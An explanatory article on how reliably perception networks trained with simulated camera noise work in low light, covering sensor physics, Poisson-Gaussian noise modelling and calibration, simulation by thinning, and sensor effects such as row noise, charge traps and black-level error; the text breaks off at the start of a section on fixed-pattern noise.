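# How reliable is machine perception trained on simulated sensor noise in low light?

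## What does a camera record when there is little light?

In low-light machine perception, a computer recognizes people, vehicles and other objects in images taken in the dark. The programs are mostly neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of example images. A detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds. A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, and a denoiser turns a grainy image into a cleaner one for a person or another network to use.

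Mistakes in low-light perception are especially dangerous in cars. In the United States, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024, 76% of them in the dark, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reported that cars that brake automatically for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars that do not, but found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The cars studied are now some years old, and camera noise is only one possible reason for the lack of difference on unlit roads.

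Improving a night-time person detector requires dark images with the people labelled, and few exist. Loh and Chan (2018) report in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* that low-light images made up under 2% of the standard collections of the time. Raw images, the sensor's digital readings before colour reconstruction, sharpening or compression, are scarcer still. Nobody can gather them from photo websites, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*, so someone has to take them at night and label them. Their collection, AODRaw, holds 7,785 raw images, 3,898 of them in low light, while ImageNet, a standard collection of ordinary pictures, holds about a million. The experiments in *FreqAdapt* (2026) still rely on AODRaw and two other collections, of 7,200 and 2,230 images.

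Many groups make dark images on a computer because, according to *FRBNet* (2025), real ones are scarce. They darken a cleaner or brighter image and add simulated noise, which imitates the grain a camera would have produced. Whether a network trained on such images can find a real pedestrian depends on how well the simulation matches what happens inside a real camera.

### From photons to a finished picture

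A sensor is a grid of pixels, and in most cameras each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the sensor records light in stages. During the exposure, photons (particles of light) hit the pixel and release electrons in the silicon. The number of electrons is proportional to the intensity of the light. The pixel's circuit turns the collected charge into a voltage and amplifies it. A converter then rounds the voltage to a whole number, which the camera stores.

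Not every photon frees an electron. The fraction that does is the quantum efficiency, one of the basic quantities in the camera-measurement standard of EMVA, the European Machine Vision Association. Another is the gain, the factor that converts electrons into digital numbers; photographers change it with the ISO setting. Cameras also add a constant, the black level, which is the digital number that stands for no light. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, write the relation as

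y = g·x + b + ε

where y is the stored number, x the number of electrons, g the gain, b the black level and ε the error from the electronics. Suppose a gain of 2 and a black level of 512. Then 4 electrons give 520 and 400 electrons give 1,312, before any error. The constant is there because errors can be negative: without it, the converter would turn every reading below zero into zero, and dark areas would come out too bright on average. It also has to be right. A program that assumes 516 instead of 512 loses 2 electrons at every pixel, which is half the light in the darker pixel and 0.5% in the brighter one.

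The raw image is the grid of numbers the camera stores. With 14 bits per pixel, as in AODRaw's camera, the numbers range from 0 to 16,383. *ILLRAW* (2026) notes that they rise linearly with the light. In a dark scene, most of them fall in a narrow band near the bottom of the range.

An image signal processor, which may be hardware or software, makes the finished picture. It fills in the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked, brightens the dark tones, usually smooths the noise and reduces the result to 8 bits, or 256 levels, per colour. These operations change the noise, so Wei and colleagues model it in the raw image.

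### Shot noise and read noise

*Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a chapter from an MIT book on computational photography, explains that two photographs of a motionless scene taken at the same settings differ slightly at every pixel. Part of the difference comes from the light. Photons arrive at random moments, so the number a pixel catches varies between exposures even under a perfectly steady lamp. This variation is called shot noise, and even a perfect sensor would record it.

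The electron counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. Its standard deviation, the typical distance of a count from the average, is the square root of the average. Where the average is 400 electrons, the standard deviation is 20, and about seven pixels in ten record between 380 and 420. Where the average is 4 electrons, the standard deviation is 2, and a pixel may easily record 2 electrons or 6. At an average of 1 electron, 37% of pixels record none.

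The rest of the difference comes from the circuits. Read noise is the random error that the electronics add when they read out a pixel, and it is present even with the lens cap on. *Photon Transfer Noise Sources*, a handbook chapter on sensor measurement, uses the term for all noise that does not depend on signal strength. Some electronic errors form stripes or repeat from image to image, and these behave differently. In *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020) give a read noise of more than 2 electrons for a high-end conventional camera with pixels 3.5 micrometres wide. Their prototype photon-counting sensor, whose pixels can register single photons, had a read noise of 0.25 electrons.

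The signal-to-noise ratio is the average signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With shot noise alone, an average of N electrons gives a ratio of N/√N, or √N, so increasing the light a hundredfold, from 4 electrons to 400, raises the ratio from 2 to 20. Read noise lowers the ratio. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent noise sources add, so read noise with a standard deviation of r electrons makes the ratio N/√(N + r²).

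| Average electrons per pixel | Shot noise alone | With read noise of 0.25 electrons | With read noise of 2 electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 19.9 |

With a signal of 400 electrons, a simulation could omit read noise and hardly anyone would notice. But when the signal is only 1 electron, read noise of 2 electrons reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by more than half, so a simulation that models read noise incorrectly produces a different kind of image from a real camera's.

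A network may still detect an object when the signal-to-noise ratio at each pixel is below 1, because it can pool many pixels. A hundred neighbouring pixels with 1 electron each together hold 100 electrons. Their pooled ratio is 10 with shot noise alone, and about 4.5 if each pixel also has a read noise of 2 electrons. This arithmetic holds only if the pixels' errors are independent. An error shared by a whole row does not shrink when a network averages along the row, which is why the assumption of independence matters so much in simulating dark images.

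### Electrons per pixel instead of lux

Lux, the usual unit of illumination, measures the light that falls on a surface, weighted by the human eye's sensitivity. The number of photons recorded also depends on the camera. Under the same lamp, an exposure four times as long collects four times as many photons, and so does a pixel with four times the area if the lens opening and focal length stay the same. Gnanasambandam and Chan illustrate this by comparing the Keck telescope, whose aperture is 10 metres wide, with an iPhone camera, whose aperture is 4.5 millimetres wide. The telescope's opening has about five million times the area.

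They therefore state the light level in photons per pixel. A related unit, electrons per pixel, is the average number of light-generated electrons that a pixel collects in one exposure. At a quantum efficiency of 60%, 10 photons yield 6 electrons on average. Electrons per pixel is the better unit for comparing noise because the signal-to-noise ratio can be calculated directly from it once the read noise is known.

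Wei and colleagues give a rough scale of 1,000 photons per pixel for a conventional photograph, 10 by moonlight and 1 by starlight. The moon and the stars are only mnemonics, since a long enough exposure also gathers 1,000 photons by moonlight. An exposure that long is impractical from a moving car, which at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, smearing everything beside the road. A wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and a flash reaches only nearby objects. Raising the gain brightens the image, but it adds no electrons and multiplies the signal and the shot noise by the same factor.

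A single number for a whole image can be misleading, because a night street contains both headlights and unlit pavements. Pais and colleagues instead averaged the electron counts inside the box around each person. In their real test images, these averages ranged from 3 electrons to more than 34,000. The box also includes some background, so a person in a dark coat in front of a lit shop window may have a high enough average to seem well lit.

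### Three uses of simulated noise

Developers train a denoiser on pairs of images of the same scene, with a noisy image as the input and a clean one as the target. A short and a long exposure make a real pair if nothing moves between them. *Learning to See in the Extremely Dark* (2025) used photographs of static scenes, with the clean images exposed 20 to 200 times as long as the dark ones. The researchers also measured the noise of a Canon and a Sony camera in an optical laboratory, adjusted their dark captures to chosen light levels and added noise to match. A denoiser trained on simulated pairs is reliable if it cleans real dark images from the intended camera as well as it cleans simulated ones, without erasing faint objects or creating false shapes from the noise.

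Training detectors and classifiers depends more on labels than on clean copies of noisy images. Simulation lets researchers reuse daylight labels, because a box drawn around a cyclist still fits after a computer darkens the image. Gnanasambandam and Chan trained classifiers on simulated images at light levels from 0.25 to 4 photons per pixel. They also tested the method on real captures, using two cameras to photograph pictures on a screen one metre away. A network is reliable here if it recognises objects in real dark images, at a stated number of electrons per pixel, with a known rate of misses and false alarms. A high score on further simulated images is weak evidence of this, since any error in the simulation affects both the training and the test images.

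Simulated noise can also test a network that has already been trained. Pais and colleagues took a detector trained on real raw images and showed it images of the same 500 well-lit people at a series of simulated light levels, to see where detection would fail. Such a test is reliable only if the detector's score matches the one it would get on real images that are equally dark.

An error in simulated noise is more dangerous in testing than in training. If a detector was trained on inaccurate noise, a test on real dark images will reveal the problem. But developers use simulated tests where they have too few real images for such a test, so if the simulation makes detection in the dark look easier than it is, they may not notice until the camera is on the road.

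### PSNR and average precision

Researchers usually score denoisers by PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. They subtract the clean reference from the restored image, square the difference at each pixel and take the mean, which gives the mean squared error, or MSE. With M for the largest possible pixel value,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

in decibels. A typical error of 10% of the full range gives 20 decibels, and 1% gives 40. Halving the typical error adds about 6 decibels.

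PSNR weighs every pixel equally, and a distant pedestrian covers few of them. In an image of a million pixels, a typical error of 3% gives a PSNR of 30.5 decibels. If a denoiser smears a person of 1,000 pixels into the road and the error there rises to 10%, the PSNR falls by only about 0.04 decibels. A denoiser can therefore raise an image's PSNR overall while removing a pedestrian from it.

The common score for detectors is average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100%. A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn one enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it found. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision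 is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Suppose a detector outputs four boxes for a scene with four pedestrians. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong and correct, so the detector misses one pedestrian. Precision is 100% at the first and second correct boxes and 75% at the third, and the missed pedestrian counts as zero. The mean of 100, 100, 75 and 0 is about 69%.

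The score also depends on how much overlap the researchers require. They usually calculate it at ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, then average the results across thresholds and kinds of object. Li and colleagues' best detector scored 34.8% on this average and 53.3% at the single threshold of 0.50. Many of the lost points are for slightly misplaced boxes, so the lower score does not mean that the detector missed two objects in three. Pais and colleagues call the averaged score "mean average precision" and, unusually, hold the confidence threshold at 0.50, so their numbers are not directly comparable with scores calculated over the whole curve.

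An automatic brake works at one confidence threshold. Two detectors with the same average precision can miss quite different numbers of pedestrians there.

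## How does the Poisson-Gaussian model describe noise, and how is noise simulated from it?

The Poisson-Gaussian model combines shot noise and read noise in one formula, which a computer can then use to generate noise. Foi, Trimeche and colleagues (2008), in *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single-Image Raw-Data*, gave the model the form now in common use. At each pixel, the stored number minus the black level is

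z = g · (P + R)

where g is the gain, P the number of electrons released by light and R the read noise in electrons. P follows a Poisson distribution with an average of N. R follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of r.

### How the noise grows with brightness

Since the read noise averages zero, the mean of z is gN. The variance takes three steps. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its average, so shot noise contributes N. Read noise is independent of it and adds r². Multiplying a quantity by g multiplies its variance by g², so the variance of z is g²(N + r²), or g · gN + g²r². As gN is the mean,

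variance = a × mean + b

with a = g and b = g²r². The letter b, which Foi and colleagues use for the variance of the read noise, does not stand for the black level here. The formula is popular because it needs only two numbers for each gain setting of a camera.

A pixel with 4 electrons of signal and 2 electrons of read noise has a variance of 4 + 2² = 8 and a standard deviation of 2.83 electrons, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 4/2.83, or 1.41. The sum of 100 such pixels with independent errors has a signal of 400 electrons and a variance of 800, which gives a ratio of 14.1. If all 100 pixels shared the same read error, the ratio would be only about 2.

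### Five assumptions

EMVA (2021) states most of the model's assumptions in its standard for camera measurement and considers the measured values meaningless if a camera does not meet those assumptions.

- **Independence between pixels.** The error at one pixel gives no information about the error next to it. Colour reconstruction, denoising and sharpening all mix neighbouring pixels, so EMVA's method excludes images that have gone through them.
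- **Independence between frames.** The error in one image gives no information about the error in the next. Averaging 100 frames therefore cuts the noise to a tenth.
- **Zero mean.** Errors above and below the true value cancel out over many readings. This requires the right black level.
- **Gaussian read noise.** Errors are symmetric and large ones are very rare. Only about one reading in 16,000 is off by more than four standard deviations.
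- **One gain for the whole image.** Every pixel converts electrons into digital numbers at the same rate, in the dark parts of the image as well as the bright ones.

The usual argument for a Gaussian distribution is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent errors approaches a bell curve. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, point out that the theorem supports only the shape of the distribution, not the assumption that neighbouring pixels have independent errors, which has to be checked on each sensor. In a Samsung phone sensor, they found noise of nearly equal strength at all spatial frequencies, from broad patches to fine grain, as independence requires, but a Foveon sensor at a high gain had mild stripes.

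### Calibration by the photon transfer method

Simulating a particular camera requires knowing its gain and read noise. The standard way to measure them is the photon transfer method. An engineer points the camera at an evenly lit surface, takes two images at the same settings and subtracts one from the other. The subtraction removes anything that is the same in both images, such as uneven lighting and fixed differences between pixels. The variances of the random errors add, so half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of a single image. The engineer also records the mean brightness above the black level, then repeats the procedure at other light levels and plots variance against mean.

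If the model holds, the points lie on a straight line. For a camera with a gain of 2 and read noise of 2 electrons:

| Average electrons per pixel | Mean above black level | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 100 | 200 | 416 |
| 400 | 800 | 1,616 |

The slope is 400/200, so the gain is 2. The line meets the vertical axis at 16, and the square root of that is 4 digital numbers, or 2 electrons after dividing by the gain. An engineer can also calculate the quantum efficiency if they know how many photons reached each pixel. The method works for ordinary cameras as well as industrial ones, and *Implementation of EMVA 1288 Standard Release 4.0 for Characterization of Image Sensors* (2023) describes its use on a commercial DSLR.

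Each gain setting needs its own calibration, but exposure time matters much less. In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth varied only the exposure time, keeping the camera and gain setting fixed, and their noise estimates differed by just 0.5% on average. Exposure time matters more when exposures are very long or the camera is hot, because heat also releases electrons in the silicon. A phone that smooths its raw images before saving them will also make the calibration inaccurate, because the measured variance will be too low.

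### Estimating the noise from ordinary images

Researchers often have no access to the camera that took their photographs, but they can still estimate a and b from a single image. Azzari and colleagues describe a method by Foi and colleagues that smooths the image, groups pixels of similar brightness, measures the mean and variance in each group and fits a curve to the results. Noise is hard to tell from texture, because a surface such as gravel varies from pixel to pixel even in a noise-free photograph. Correlated noise also causes errors, because many single-image methods filter out broad patterns to remove the scene, and the filter can remove part of the noise too.

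Azzari and colleagues took 30 identical photographs of two bananas against a dark background with the Samsung sensor. From just one of them, they estimated a = 0.004315 and b = 0.00005814, on a scale where 1 is the brightest value the camera can store. The variance across all 30 photographs provides a check on these estimates:

| Mean brightness | Variance across the 30 photographs | a × mean + b |
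|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.00017 |
| 0.3 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 0.7 | 0.0029 | 0.0031 |
| 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 |

The formula fits well in every row except the brightest, where many readings reach the top of the scale and can't go any higher. If zero on this scale is the black level, the estimates correspond to a read noise of about 1.8 electrons and a maximum reading of about 230 electrons. The fit is good evidence for the model on one sensor in moderate light, but it doesn't test the model below about 6 electrons, the level of the darkest row.

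Estimating the noise parameters is easier when a noisy image is paired with a clean one of the same scene. One way is to group pixels by their clean value, measure how far the noisy values in each group scatter around it, and fit the line as in a calibration. *PoGaIN* (Bähler, El Helou and colleagues, 2022) instead solves two equations for the two unknowns, one based on the variance of the noisy image and the other on its average cubed deviation, which measures lopsidedness. On 62,500 simulated pairs, the mean squared error of its gain estimates was 0.000003, compared with about 3,150 for Foi's single-image method. A few very large errors account for most of Foi's figure, since three quarters of that method's squared errors were below 0.0006.

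The test favours methods that rely on the model, because the model generated all the noise. Bähler and colleagues also left out clipping, which cuts off values outside the range a camera can store. With a real camera, someone has to make the clean image first. *Target Aware Poisson-Gaussian Noise Parameters Estimation from Noisy Images* (Objois, Okumuş and Bähler, 2022) suggests using long exposures to reduce the shot noise and averaging several images to reduce the read noise. Plötz and Roth used pairs of images, one taken at low gain and the other at high gain. On photographs of a colour chart, their estimates of the noise's standard deviation agreed with those from Foi's method to within 0.3% on average. Both methods use the same formula, so their agreement shows that the fitting works but would not reveal an error in the formula.

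### Replacing Poisson noise with Gaussian noise

Many simulations draw a single Gaussian error at each pixel, with variance a × mean + b, instead of sampling from a Poisson distribution. This gives the right mean and variance but the wrong shape, because a Gaussian distribution is symmetric and a Poisson distribution has a longer tail on the bright side.

In a dark patch of a million pixels averaging 1 electron each, with no read noise, the Poisson distribution produces about 19,000 bright specks (1.9% of pixels) with 4 or more electrons. The Gaussian substitute, rounded to whole electrons, produces about 6,000 (0.6%). Before rounding, 16% of the Gaussian values are also below zero, which is impossible for an electron count.

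Statisticians measure this lopsidedness by the skewness, which is zero for any symmetric distribution. For a Poisson count it is 1/√N. Symmetric read noise dilutes it to N/(N + r²)^1.5, which gives these values:

| Average electrons per pixel | No read noise | Read noise of 0.25 electrons | Read noise of 2 electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
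| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With 2 electrons of read noise, the skewness is at most about 0.19 at any light level, so a Gaussian approximation introduces little error when simulating a conventional camera. With 0.25 electrons of read noise, as in a photon-counting sensor, the skew matters when the average signal is below about 10 electrons. The sensor's readings also cluster around whole numbers of electrons, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce. Azzari and colleagues, who compared the two distributions without read noise, call the Gaussian a relatively good approximation for averages of 5 or more.

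*A Physics Based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low Light Raw* (2020) reports that the Gaussian version matches real noise in daylight and moderately low light but not in severe darkness, where, for example, it does not reproduce visible banding. A true Poisson distribution would not fix this, because bands are errors that many pixels share.

### Clipping at black

The black level lets a camera store negative errors, but much software subtracts it and then sets negative values to zero, which breaks the assumption that the noise has zero mean.

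Consider a pixel that receives no light and has 2 electrons of read noise. Half its readings are negative and become zero, while the positive half stays as it was. The average is now 0.4 times the read noise, or 0.8 electrons. Azzari and colleagues give the general formula. If m is the true signal divided by the standard deviation s of the noise, the average after clipping is

s · (m · Φ(m) + φ(m))

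where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at m and Φ the area under it to the left of m. With the same read noise, a signal of 1 electron averages about 1.5 after clipping, and 4 electrons average about 4.1. The bias disappears in brighter areas, but in the darkest ones it reduces contrast. A coat that reflects 1 electron per pixel in front of a background that reflects none now differs from it by 0.7 electrons.

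Clipping also makes dark areas look less noisy, as the standard deviation of the unlit pixel falls from 2 electrons to about 1.2. Averaging more frames does not remove the bias. Plötz and Roth criticise earlier collections of test images for making "clean" references by averaging clipped frames, which makes the dark parts of those references too bright. A simulation should therefore clip where the real camera and its software do.

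### Darkening a bright image by thinning

Darkening a labelled daylight image by multiplying every value by a constant reduces the noise far too much.

Suppose a pixel averages 400 electrons in a bright image and should average 4 in the simulated dark one. Shot noise in the bright image has a variance of 400. Multiplying the image by 0.01 gives the correct mean of 4, but it reduces the variance to 0.04 (400 × 0.01²), whereas a real dark image would have a variance of 4. The simulated image therefore has much less grain than a real one, with a shot-noise signal-to-noise ratio of 20 instead of 2.

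Thinning keeps each recorded electron with a fixed probability p, here 0.01. Weaker light has the same effect in a real camera, since each photon is independently less likely to arrive. For a pixel with exactly 400 electrons, the number kept has a variance of 400 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 3.96. The variation already present in the bright image adds 0.04, giving the total of 4 expected for a Poisson count with a mean of 4. Pais and colleagues ran a person detector on thinned, scaled and real dark images. Thinning consistently brought the detector's scores closer to those on the real images than scaling did.

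A third method multiplies the image by p and then draws fresh Poisson noise around the result. This makes the variance too high, because the image keeps its old noise, scaled by p, in addition to the new noise. The excess is trivial for a large reduction but not for a small one. Going from 400 electrons to 4 gives a variance of 4.04 instead of 4, while going from 400 to 200 gives 300 instead of 200.

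The bright image also contains read noise, which thinning nearly removes. If the read noise is 2 electrons, its variance of 4 shrinks by a factor of p² to 0.0004. A real camera adds its full read noise at any light level, so the simulation has to restore it. Otherwise, the 4-electron pixel would have a variance of 4 instead of 8. When the light is reduced only slightly, more of the original read noise remains, so the simulation should add less. The variance to add is the dark image's r² minus p² times the bright image's r². When the light is halved, that is 4 − 1 = 3.

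### The full recipe

Starting from a well-lit raw image, the procedure is as follows.

1. Measure the gain, black level and read noise of the camera at the gain settings of both the bright image and the dark image to be made.
2. Subtract the black level from every pixel and divide by the gain to get electrons. Round to whole numbers and set negative values to zero. This clipping adds up to 0.8 electrons to unlit pixels if the read noise is 2 electrons, but thinning to 1% reduces the error to 0.008.
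3. Choose the target number of electrons per pixel and divide it by the average in the bright image. The result is p.
4. Thin the image by drawing, separately for each pixel, how many of its electrons to keep.
5. Add Gaussian read noise, drawn separately for each pixel, with the variance calculated above.
6. Multiply by the gain for the dark image and add the black level.
7. Round to whole numbers, and replace values outside the sensor's range with the nearest value it can store.
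8. Process the image exactly as the deployed system would, and reuse the labels of the bright image.

A pixel with a stored value of 1,312, a gain of 2 and a black level of 512 holds 400 electrons. Thinning to 1% might keep 5 of them, and the read noise might be −1.3 electrons, for a total of 3.7. Multiplying by 2 and adding 512 gives 519.4, which the simulation stores as 519.

Rounding and shrinking are easy to get wrong. Plötz and Roth cite evidence that whether noisy values are rounded to whole numbers can change how denoisers compare with one another. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels and alters the noise, so it belongs after step 7, and only if the real system does it too. For this reason, Pais and colleagues cut their large raw images into slices instead of shrinking them.

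The simulation changes only the amount of light, so a street photographed at noon keeps its noon shadows and has no lit headlights, however few electrons remain.

### Starting from a finished picture

Labelled raw images are scarce, so developers often convert finished pictures back to approximate raw images before adding noise. Pais and colleagues tested a detector that was trained first on ImageNet pictures converted this way and then on real raw images.

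The conversion runs the camera's processing backwards. Plötz and Roth list the main processing steps as white balance, filling in the missing colours, conversion to a standard colour space and gamma correction, which brightens dark tones. A program undoes the gamma correction, the colour conversion and the white balance, then discards two of the three colours at each pixel. Undoing the gamma correction is essential because values in the finished image are not proportional to light. With a typical gamma of 2.2, a value of 128 out of 255 represents 22% of the light of white and 64 represents only 5%, so halving the value would remove more than three quarters of the light.

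The recipe then needs further assumptions. The program needs the camera's brightness curve and colour settings, which vary between cameras and sometimes between pictures. It cannot recover detail lost to overexposure, smoothing, compression or reduction to 256 levels. It also has to treat the picture as free of noise, because the remaining grain no longer follows the Poisson-Gaussian model. That is reasonable for a sharp daylight photograph that will be darkened a hundredfold, but much less so for a grainy one that will be darkened by half.

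Thinning can't be applied to a finished picture, because the picture doesn't record electron counts. The developer instead has to choose how many electrons white represents, and then draw Poisson noise around the darkened values. If white represents 10,000 electrons, darkening to 1% leaves 100 in the white areas and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 from shot noise. If white represents 1,000, the same darkening leaves 10 electrons and a ratio of 3.2. The light level of the simulated image therefore depends on a choice that can't be checked against the original picture.

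## Where do the model's independence assumptions fail inside the sensor?

The Poisson-Gaussian model describes light better than it describes electronics. Photons from lamps, headlights and the sky arrive almost independently of one another, so *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) treats photon counts as strictly Poisson. Pixels differ in how strongly they respond to light, but mostly by less than 3% of the signal. At a signal of 4 electrons, 3% is 0.12 electrons, far below the shot noise of 2 electrons. At 10,000 electrons, it is 300 electrons, three times the shot noise, so uneven response is mainly a problem in bright images.

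The serious failures come from the circuits that read the pixels. They are easiest to study in dark frames, where no light masks them.

### Row noise

Most cameras read a sensor one row at a time. If a voltage in the readout circuit wavers while the camera reads a row, every pixel value in that row shifts by the same amount, and the next row shifts by a different amount. Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, traces the wavering to the converters that turn voltages into numbers.

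Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, looked for row noise in a Sony A7S2 and a Nikon D850. They took images in a dark room with the lens capped and the shortest exposure the camera allowed, then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves of different directions and spacings. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel spreads evenly over all these waves. The cameras' spectra instead had a bright vertical line through the centre, which is what horizontal stripes produce.

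The researchers measured the stripes by averaging each row. A row has thousands of pixels, so the independent errors nearly cancel and the shared error remains. A standard statistical test did not reject a Gaussian distribution for these row errors, but this does not show that they are Gaussian. Vertical stripes were generally negligible.

Simulating row noise requires one more parameter, its standard deviation. The program draws one Gaussian value for each row and adds it to every pixel in that row, so the noise in those pixels is no longer independent. Row noise is still independent between frames, so the program draws new values for each image. Row noise and read noise both grow with the gain, so a realistic simulation has to choose their levels together.

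### Charge traps and heavy tails

After subtracting the row noise, Wei and colleagues sorted the remaining readings and plotted them against the values a Gaussian distribution predicts. If the distribution fits, the points lie on a straight line, and a score called R² is close to 1. In their example, the Gaussian scored 0.886. Most readings followed it, but there were more large errors than it predicts. A Tukey lambda distribution, which has an adjustable parameter for the heaviness of its tails, scored 0.972. The best value of that parameter differed between cameras, so the tails measured on one camera are a poor guide to those on another.

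Much of the tail comes from defects in the transistor that amplifies a pixel's signal. *Particle and Photon Detection*, a review of sensor physics, gives the usual explanation, which is that electrons tunnel in and out of traps in the transistor's insulating oxide layer. Each capture or release shifts the output by a fixed step. Engineers call the result random telegraph noise.

Chao, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Analysis of the Random Telegraph Noise in a 1.1 μm Pixel*, measured every pixel of an 8.3-megapixel test sensor over 5,000 dark frames. The median read noise was 1.55 electrons, but in the noisiest pixels it reached 27. When they bypassed the pixel amplifiers, the long tail disappeared and the noise was close to Gaussian. *Reduction of CMOS Image Sensor Read Noise to Enable Photon Counting* also reports heavy-tailed noise from the pixel amplifier and Gaussian noise from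 the remaining circuits.

The individual readings are also evidence of traps. To cancel other errors, the sensor reads each pixel twice in quick succession and subtracts one reading from the other. If a trap fills or empties between the two readings, the result jumps up or down by one step; otherwise it stays near zero. A noisy pixel's results therefore cluster around three values, whereas a Gaussian has a single peak. About 1% of the pixels behaved as if they had one trap, and these made up 70 to 90% of the pixels with more than 10 electrons of noise.

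Even a small share of bad pixels can make a single Gaussian a poor model of read noise. Suppose that 99% of a million pixels have 1.5 electrons of read noise and 1% have 10, and that each pixel's own errors are Gaussian. About 3,200 readings per frame will then be wrong by more than 10 electrons. A single Gaussian with the same overall variance (a standard deviation of 1.8 electrons) would produce practically none. The large errors also occur among the same 10,000 pixels in every frame, whereas a simulation that draws every pixel's noise from one heavy-tailed distribution places them at new random positions each time.

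In this sensor, each group of four pixels shared an amplifier, and Chao and colleagues found that noise levels within a group were highly correlated, so noisy pixels come in clusters. They compared noise levels measured over thousands of frames, which does not show whether the four pixels have the same error in the same frame.

Calibrating every pixel separately would capture this, at least while the sensor is new. In *Random Telegraph Noise Degradation Caused by Hot Carrier Injection*, Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023) put a sensor under electrical stress and found that new traps appeared abruptly in a small percentage of devices. Stress tests speed up ageing, so we can't infer from this how often traps would appear in a car in normal use, but it is a reason to repeat the calibration.

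### Black-level error

Black-level error shifts a whole image, or one of its colour channels, by a constant. This violates the assumption that errors average zero, and also the assumption of independence, because all the affected pixels share the same error. Wei and colleagues assumed zero-mean noise in 2020, then added an offset for each colour to their noise model in 2021.

*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study, finds that the true black level depends mainly on the ISO setting but also drifts with exposure time and sensor temperature, so the black level a camera stores with each raw image can be wrong. For example, the Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge, a phone in a widely used image collection, stores a black level of zero although its sensor has an offset.

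Hardly anyone would notice a small offset in the raw values of a bright image. But low-light software often multiplies those values by 100 or more to make the scene visible, and this multiplies the offset too. At a factor of 100, an offset of 0.05% of the sensor's range becomes 5%. If the offset differs between colours, black areas turn purple or green.

Mohammadi and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the offset and subtract it before denoising. In one test, they applied a denoiser trained without black-level error to real Nikon images exposed for 1/200 of the reference time. Subtracting the estimated offset first raised the denoiser's PSNR from 40.81 to 42.75 decibels.

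Adding random offsets to the training noise lowered the score on these images to 40.20. A denoiser working on small areas apparently can't distinguish a slightly wrong black level from a slightly brighter scene. The offset estimator had the same problem. When the researchers cut each image into 256 × 256 pixel squares and processed them separately, the estimator's advantage vanished and the score fell to 37.54.

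The benefit of the correction depends on the size of the error. The correction gave no consistent improvement on another collection of images, which needed only two- to fourfold brightening.

### Small errors at the size of an object

A distant person might occupy 32 × 32 pixels of an image. If each pixel has 4 electrons of signal and 2 electrons of read noise, its independent error is 2.83 electrons, as before. Averaging all 1,024 pixels divides that error by 32, leaving 0.088 electrons.

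Row noise of only 0.5 electrons adds as much noise to the patch average as all the independent noise together. The patch covers 32 rows, so averaging divides the row noise by √32 instead of 32, leaving 0.088 electrons. Averaging doesn't reduce a black-level error of 0.3 electrons at all.

| Patch size in pixels | Independent noise | Row noise | Black-level error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
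| 1 × 1 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.89 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The combined column is the square root of the sum of the squares. At one pixel, the two shared errors raise the total by 2%, so someone checking the simulation pixel by pixel could easily miss them. In the 32 × 32 patch, which could be the size of an object, they make the total 3.7 times what the Poisson-Gaussian model predicts.

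Shape also affects how much row noise remains in the average. A standing figure 16 pixels wide and 64 tall has the same area as the square patch but covers more rows, so the remaining row noise falls to 0.063 electrons. For a figure lying across the road, 64 pixels wide and 16 tall, it is 0.125 electrons.

Detection depends on contrast, though, and a shared error can cancel when a network compares two areas. A uniform black-level error raises the pixel values of a person and the background equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Row noise cancels between areas side by side in the same rows, but not between a person's legs and the road below them. The offset still does harm if software clips negative values or multiplies pixel values to brighten the image or balance the colours. For example, a person who produces a signal of 4 electrons against a background of 2 is twice as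 bright as the background, but an offset of 0.3 electrons reduces that ratio to 4.3 to 2.3, or 1.87.

### The dispute over fixed-pattern noise

Fixed-pattern noise comes from small manufacturing differences between pixels, such as in the voltages at which their transistors switch on. Each pixel's error repeats from frame to frame, so the model is wrong to assume that noise is independent between frames.

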